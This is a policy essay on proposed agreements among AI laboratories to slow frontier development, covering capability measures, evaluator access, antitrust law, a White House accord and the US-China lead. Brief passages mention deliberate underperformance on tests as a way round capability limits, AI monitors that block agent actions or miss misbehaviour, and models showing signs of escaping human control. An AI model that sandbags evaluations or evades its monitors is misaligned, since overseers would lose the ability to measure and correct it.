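A capability score would include the gains from reinforcement learning, but a developer learns the score only after building the model. There is also no measure of AI on which each extra point means the same improvement, the way each degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature (Lewis, 2026, *General capability*). This is a bigger problem for a limit on how many points capability may rise each year than for a fixed ceiling, which only requires evaluators to rank models reliably.

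| Measure | When the developer knows the result | How it could advance without breaking the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Before training | Find more efficient methods |
| Perplexity | During pretraining | Do more reinforcement learning |
| Capability score | After training | Make the model do badly on the tests |

Since each measure has a different loophole, a combination would be harder to evade. An agency could use computing power to decide which projects to watch, perplexity to decide when a run must pause for tests, and capability scores to detect gains from later training. Kaplan supports sharing loss data but wants companies to also measure capability after all training, whether a model can evade its monitors, and how much AI is accelerating research. The blog thezvi quotes a METR employee, Tenobrus, who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but thinks it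 is much better than computing power alone.

Under Pachocki's plan, the companies would also need a measure of monitoring to decide when to lift a limit. Anthropic has published some figures, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Anthropic studied more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time. Its monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 in all. A second system, which reviews records afterwards, flags one or two cases in every thousand. But these figures don't include what the monitors missed. To estimate that, evaluators would have to plant known misbehaviour and count how much the monitors caught.

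### What evaluators have seen so far

Someone with an employee's access could read training plans, check which jobs were running on which chips and see test results for unreleased models. No evaluator is known to have used such access to enforce an agreement between competitors, but METR's work at Anthropic shows how much a company can let outsiders see.

For an earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR received a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR saw much more for its autumn assessment, including Anthropic's forecasts for future models.

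Anthropic could redact anything not already public from what METR published, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews' German reprint of METR's November report. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

A pact would require much less disclosure than a public report would. OpenAI would need to know only whether Anthropic had crossed the agreed limit, not how it had improved its training. An evaluator that both companies trusted could answer yes or no and keep everything else secret. But its contract would have to let it give that answer to a competitor quickly, because cooperation can collapse when detection takes too long.

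McCandlish said in a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted that METR's review was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised in September. Amodei says Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will allow them in at least some form.

Even an embedded evaluator could miss a secret project, such as one in a data centre rented under another company's name. The evaluator would need a complete list of the laboratory's chips, which it could compare with records from suppliers and cloud companies. Employees who were free to report such a project would help too.

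### Why nobody outside can date a training run

To confirm that Anthropic postponed its training run, an outsider would need evidence of both the original plan and the actual start. As techtrenches.dev points out, all the evidence for both comes from Anthropic.

Satellite pictures would not help much, because a data centre draws electricity and gives off heat whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Nobody can tell from a model released in June whether its developer began training it in November or January. Researchers also run many smaller experiments before a big training run, and a company could call the early weeks of pretraining another experiment.

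An evaluator inside the company could check when a training run actually started from the records of the software that assigns jobs to chips. It could check the planned start date only if it had seen the plan before the company announced the delay. Laboratories could solve this by giving evaluators their training schedules in advance, along with a definition of when a run begins. A company then couldn't invent a start date and claim to have postponed it.

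### The missile treaty as a precedent

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which Anthropic took as a loose model, shows that bitter rivals can check each other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They exchanged lists of how many missiles they had and where, and inspectors visited the sites to check the lists. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

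American inspectors also lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors beside an American one in Utah. They checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. They didn't need to know how the missiles worked, so each side could prove it was complying without revealing its designs. An evaluator that only reported whether a laboratory had crossed a limit would similarly protect trade secrets.

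AI development would be harder to inspect than missiles were under the INF Treaty. A missile is a large object with one purpose, and cutting it up destroys it. A laboratory needs its chips to serve customers, can switch them to training within hours, and can copy a finished model onto a few disks. The treaty also banned a whole class of missile, so finding a single one proved a violation. Most of the laboratories' proposals would allow training up to some limit, so an evaluator would have to measure each company's training against that limit.

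The treaty's end also shows why an AI agreement would need to settle in advance who decides whether a company has cheated and what happens next. Regular inspections stopped in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied, and the argument lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019. Frontier laboratories now replace their best models within months, so an AI agreement could be outdated before even a one-year dispute was resolved.

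### Why a pact to slow down may be illegal

The United States and the Soviet Union had the legal power to make a treaty, but antitrust law may bar American AI companies from agreeing to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally treat a deal between competitors to fix prices or restrict output as illegal regardless of its effects, and judge many other agreements by their overall effect on competition. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see a slowdown pact as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation.

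An agreement between laboratories might be unlawful even if its motive is safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, because companies can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Laboratories that defended a pact by saying that competition makes AI unsafe would be making much the same argument.

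Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, reports that American competition lawyers disagree about the legal risk, and recalls a European case against carmakers. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Unlike the carmakers, who held back a safety improvement, the laboratories would be limiting capability for the sake of safety. But the case shows that regulators can punish an agreement about technical development even when it doesn't fix prices.

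Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself, but they object to what they call the "shortcut" of collective restraint. They want to represent other subscribers across the country.

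*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers built the complaint from public statements, including Amodei's remark that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace. But companies that act alike without agreeing do not break the Sherman Act, so the plaintiffs must show that several executives' praise for an essay amounted to an agreement. The evidence for that looks thin, since no laboratory has publicly slowed its training to match another. Even a weak case can make companies cautious, though, because successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

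### Do the companies need an exemption?

Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the laboratories "or at least enable" them. Companies have since approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The best argument for an exemption is that the most important terms of a pact, such as a common limit or a shared stopping date, are also the most likely to be illegal. Existing law offers only partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, for example, makes joint research ventures less risky, but it is better suited to companies that want to develop safety tests together than to companies that want to do less research. Holland & Knight suggest that companies may need new protection from Congress.

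Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and argue that the companies can structure their safety talks so that they don't need one. This seems right for much of what the laboratories have proposed. They can publish safety methods, hire the same evaluators and independently decide to slow down. They can also lobby together for a law that would bind them all, because the courts protect joint appeals to the government.

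The argument is weaker for a real joint stop. If three chief executives agreed not to train past a loss of 0.70 before July, that would be more than a talk about safety, however carefully they arranged the meeting. A narrow exemption could cover such an agreement without giving the companies general permission to collude. It could name the measure, expire after a year unless Congress renewed it, require a government observer and forbid any discussion of prices or customers. Doctorow's suspicion that the companies want to escape ruinous spending is a good reason to keep the exemption narrow.

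The Trump administration has shown no interest in granting one and has called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to protect their position from competitors. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes Trump as saying that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX". Even if the administration promised not to prosecute, customers could still sue, because only Congress can change the statute.

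### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration has instead asked companies to improve their own controls. On 29 September Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from the three laboratories and from Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, did not sign either.

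IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes four duties:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Its controls should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
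3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies set dates for these duties when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December each will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for its controls. By 31 January each will have minimum internal standards in place. The companies committed to less for their boards, whose committees "will aim" to meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

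Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that a company that misses a date faces no penalty. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding", while Trump has called it "morally binding". Missing a public deadline agreed with the president would still embarrass the companies, so they will probably hire the auditors, but it is less certain what the auditors will do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor or specified how to test models, so two companies could both comply and still produce results that nobody could compare.

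Because the accord sets no limit on speed, a laboratory could satisfy all four duties and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed. Its auditor would report to its own board, which may not want to share the findings with a competitor. So the accord would bring outsiders into all three laboratories without giving any laboratory evidence that the others had slowed down.

It could still lead to something stronger, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Altman wants to discuss perplexity as part of that work. If the companies agreed on a common test and let their auditors run it, they would solve part of the measurement problem. They would still need legal protection to use the test to set a joint limit.

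### What a law would add

Legislation could solve several of these problems. Congress could choose the measure, let an agency inspect chips and training records, and punish companies that broke the limit. A company that obeyed such a law would not be colluding, so it would need no antitrust exemption. The law would also cover developers that refused to sign the accord and newcomers that reached the frontier later.

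The five principles that Amodei published in November cover much of this, but only in outline. According to techtrenches.dev, his essay named no bill text, sponsor or committee for the speed limit. Anthropic had earlier drafted a bill, but it would have let a judge halt a model only if disaster was imminent. The Casar and Sanders bill would go much further and ban superintelligence outright, but neither Trump nor the laboratories support such a ban.

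The accord allows for its duties to become law "over time". That would make audits compulsory, but Congress would have to add a limit on speed separately. Trump has also said he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he has not named members or said what powers it would have. A separate order gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence", which could help Congress decide which models a future law should cover.

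## Would Chinese developers overtake a slower United States?

A law could bind every laboratory in the United States without slowing DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI. If Chinese developers then pulled ahead, Congress would face great pressure to repeal it. The danger of their pulling ahead depends on how far behind they are and how much of their progress comes from following American work.

### How far behind Chinese models are

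Since 2023, American companies have built every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen, according to Epoch AI. In a recent example from a reply in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 162, on 23 October, exactly six months after OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro first exceeded that score.

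The gap between Chinese and US models seemed to be closing until the summer. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, though the index had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* says the gap could grow to nine months.

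These estimates measure how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this from the forward gap, the time Chinese developers will need to reach today's frontier. The forward gap matters more for a slowdown, and it may be longer. If American progress has doubled in speed, as METR found at Anthropic, a Chinese developer moving at the old speed would need fourteen months to match the last seven months of American progress.

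### What the gap would be without American help

In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk published an analysis of how a slowdown by American companies would affect Chinese AI. It estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not closely follow American work. It also suggests adding about two months to the gap between public models, because American companies often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

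The longer estimate starts from work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank:

1. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capability has risen with computing power in the past, that advantage should give a lead of about 13 months.
3. The institute estimates, from scarce evidence, that training on American models' outputs recovers about 6.5 of those months.

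Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. Copying is worth two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 16. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in chips at 9 to 1 between the two countries and about 3.5 to 1 between a leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart. On the same scale, these advantages correspond to leads of about 10 and 6 months. If the comparison between single laboratories is the right one, chips alone explain today's gap, and Chinese developers gain much less from following than ChinaTalk argues.

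### How Chinese developers follow

The best-documented method is distillation. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, records its answers and, where possible, its reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. Distillation is valuable because American companies now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, and a follower can copy the solutions their models find. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it was trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

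In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026) summarised Anthropic's first detailed report on distillation, which described three Chinese companies using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 180 million messages over five months to five companies. Moonshot denies that distillation produced Kimi K3's gains, and Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique.

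American companies have begun to hide their models' full reasoning and block suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects distillers to find ways round them. Resellers still offer access through foreign proxies. Customers can also still see a coding agent's edits and commands, and a Chinese developer can run tests to see which of them worked. Coding is a particularly worrying skill to leak because it helps most in automating AI research.

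Published ideas help too, as does knowing that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

A follower can also adopt efficiency improvements that others paid to discover, without repeating their failed experiments. It buys training data and practice environments months later, when sellers charge far less for them.

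Theft could reduce the American lead more than any of these, because a spy who copied a model's weights would erase it at once. Parrack warns that American laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against a hostile state. A slowdown would give them time to improve their security, as Anthropic did during its training delay.

Except for theft, these methods offer a follower little once it has caught up. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade his AI division to distil other companies' models, partly because he thought copying Claude could help ByteDance catch up but would hardly let it surpass Claude. If American developers stopped advancing, Chinese developers would need to make their own discoveries to overtake them.

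### Limits on inputs and longer holds

ChinaTalk considers two forms of American restraint. The government could limit what goes into research, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate it. Or companies could develop models at full speed but test them for longer before release.

Limits on inputs slow American developers directly, while Chinese developers can still learn from whatever the Americans release. On the Institute for Progress's scale, halving the computing power for research would shorten the American lead by about 3.25 months, close to the four months in Gan's model. Cutting it to a quarter would shorten the lead by 6.5 months, roughly today's gap. The AI Futures Project's cap, which leaves about 5 per cent for capability research, would shorten it by nearly 11 months if laboratories now use half their computing power for that purpose. The United States would stay ahead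 under that cap only if China, without American help, really is about 13 months behind.

ChinaTalk expects reasonable limits to use up only part of the lead. Parrack is more optimistic, estimating that 3.5 times the computing power makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root. A leading American laboratory could therefore match a Chinese counterpart's speed with less than a third of its own chips, leaving the rest for safety, security and customers.

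Waiting longer to release a finished model does not slow American research, and it delays when Chinese developers can learn from the model. Suppose a Chinese laboratory takes 6.5 months after an American model's release to match it, but would take 13 months after the model's completion to match it without learning from it.

| Event | Immediate release | Six-month hold |
|---|---|---|
| American laboratory finishes the model | Month 0 | Month 0 |
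| Customers and distillers get access | Month 0 | Month 6 |
| Chinese laboratory matches it by following | Month 6.5 | Month 12.5 |
| Chinese laboratory would match it unaided | Month 13 | Month 13 |

The hold nearly doubles the real lead, although the public still sees the Chinese model arrive 6.5 months after the American one. The transition would look worse than it was, because American releases would stop for six months while Chinese developers caught up with the latest ones. A politician watching a leaderboard could easily conclude that the policy had failed.

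But ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, because capability inside the companies grows as fast as before. Recursive self-improvement could continue in secret. Fudenberg and Koh found that longer concealment makes pacing harder to sustain, so the policy that best protects the lead over China could weaken a domestic agreement.

### Chips and export controls

The case for a durable American lead depends mainly on chips. According to 80,000 Hours, by the end of 2027 about two-thirds of China's AI computing power will come from American chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled or rented abroad. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers.

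The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but for years its rules let Chinese companies rent the same chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department restricted these rentals too. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, suppliers now need a licence to provide chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than the computing power of about 760 H100s. Rented chips make up about a fifth of China's computing power and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models.

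In ChinaTalk's model, each tenth of this rented computing power that the rule stops sets back China's supply of frontier computing by a little over a month at the end of 2028, so stopping half would set it back five to six months. The delay in capability could be shorter because Chinese developers can still distil.

Enforcement is uncertain. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend content, an exemption officials could interpret broadly, and does not cover data centres inside the United States. Still, the rule seems to have had some effect already. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 model, due in November, could be delayed until 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said that without overseas computing, the company's major releases could come more than a year apart instead of about six months apart.

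Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that three of China's largest companies, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, are believed to hold large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, and that more are said to be waiting in Hong Kong. The US controls also encourage China to build its own chips. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) reports that Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on in-house chips. But China is short of fast memory, and only about 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips this year use Chinese-made memory.

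A Chinese government project could reduce the American advantage sooner than new factories could. If Beijing pooled the chips of four equal developers, the project would more than offset a leading American laboratory's 3.5-fold advantage over each of them. Parrack considers this possibility among the objections to his case.

Other Chinese strengths matter less over a slowdown of a year or two. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that abundant electricity cannot replace missing chips, and that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Chinese developers have also found ways to save computing power, but ChinaTalk sees little reason to expect laboratories with fewer chips to make such discoveries faster than those with more, and American companies can copy them.

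### Open-weight models

A US-only stop could be unsafe even if China never took the lead, because Chinese companies release most of their best models with open weights. If American laboratories stopped at a dangerous level of capability, a similarly powerful model might be free to download about six months later, and nobody could withdraw it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* cites a joint American and British assessment that put the Chinese model Kimi K3 about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities.

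This is an argument for using the time to strengthen defences and for seeking China's agreement. It's a weaker argument for racing, because faster American progress gives Chinese developers better models to copy. If copying helps as much as ChinaTalk says, slowing the leader also delays the day when anyone can download a model with a given capability.

### Does racing make China race?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country harms its own interests by racing. They first accept most of their opponents' assumptions, including that AGI would let whoever controlled it dominate everyone else. Even then, they argue, the winner could lose control of its AI, provoke a preventive war or destabilise its own society by changing it too quickly. They then question whether coming first would bring such dominance. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China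 AI Race* offers some commercial support for this doubt, since the most-used model in the coding tool Cursor changed almost every month in 2025.

They also claim that racing makes an opponent race, and the illustrative payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma help to show how much that matters. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If American racing made Chinese racing certain, the United States would get 2 by racing. It would get 3 × (1 − *q*) on average by holding back, where *q* is the chance that China races anyway, so restraint would be better if *q* were below one-third. Counting the dangers of a race as well would make restraint worthwhile at higher values of *q*.

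The answer depends heavily on China's intentions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly describes a Chinese strategy of staying one or two years behind in models while spreading AI through factories and weapons.

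Chinese companies may race whatever Beijing intends. According to Mint, small developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are unprofitable and must keep releasing models to raise money. They would probably not stop just because American companies had, and even if Beijing is not racing now, it could start once it saw a chance to lead. An American slowdown is therefore safest when it is gradual, when evaluators can track Chinese progress, and when American companies can speed up again. Under those conditions, the United States could begin slowing down without being sure of China's intentions.

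### What the two governments have promised

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a September summit in Washington to hold a dialogue on AI risks and create a channel for reporting incidents. Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador* notes that the two sides have yet to define an AI incident or decide which ones to report.

They discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

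The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay is strong evidence that people close to the leadership take loss of control seriously, but it doesn't require companies to do anything.

Chinese officials and experts have rejected a general slowdown. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* quotes the state newspaper *China Daily* calling Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, put development first. But he also proposed restricting systems that could exceed their design or change their own goals. Amodei wants to limit full recursive self-improvement to prevent something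 similar. A narrow agreement on such systems looks more attainable than one on the overall speed of AI development.

Beijing can restrain Chinese AI companies when it wants to. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that the companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI. Most of the testing under those rules concerns political and social content.

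So far, neither government has made a binding commitment to the other to limit frontier development. American export controls have legal force, but they restrict only China's progress. They may let the United States slow down alone for longer, but they may also make Beijing less willing to join a slowdown, particularly if it sees calls for pacing as part of the same effort to hold China back.

### How long a US-only slowdown could last

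If American developers advance at a fraction *f* of the Chinese pace, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(1 − *f*) months. The table assumes that Chinese developers continue at their current pace.

| Estimate of the lead | Complete halt | Half the Chinese pace | Three-quarters of the Chinese pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch AI's smallest gap) | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 7 months (Epoch AI's average) | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
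| 9 months (the average plus ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models) | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| 6 to 12 months (Amodei) | 6 to 12 months | 12 to 24 months | 24 to 48 months |
| 13.5 months (ChinaTalk, if China could not follow) | 13.5 months | 27 months | 54 months |

Lifland expects Amodei's proposed waiting period to cause a delay of up to about five months, which would fit within most of these estimated leads. A complete one-year halt would fit only within the last estimate or the top of Amodei's range. None of the leads is long enough for the many years of slower progress that Lifland thinks necessary, so his case for an agreement with China holds even under the more optimistic estimates.

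The table would be too optimistic if a Chinese developer automated its research while American companies held back, and too pessimistic if chip controls slowed Chinese progress. The table also assumes that the United States would accept using up its whole lead. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer.

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, which provides an early test of whether longer holds delay Chinese developers. If they need about seven months from a model's release to match it, one of them should match Mythos around January 2027, eleven months after Anthropic began holding it back. A match well before then would suggest that the hold had delayed them little. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think-tank, has forecast a match in February 2027.

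The new chip rule offers another test. Some data centres that already rent chips to Chinese companies need permission to continue after 17 February 2027. If Chinese models are still only six or seven months behind a year later, with rented chips mostly cut off and distillation suppressed, China's own research must be stronger than ChinaTalk estimates. If the gap has grown towards 13 months, the United States could slow down for longer than today's public rankings suggest without losing its lead.
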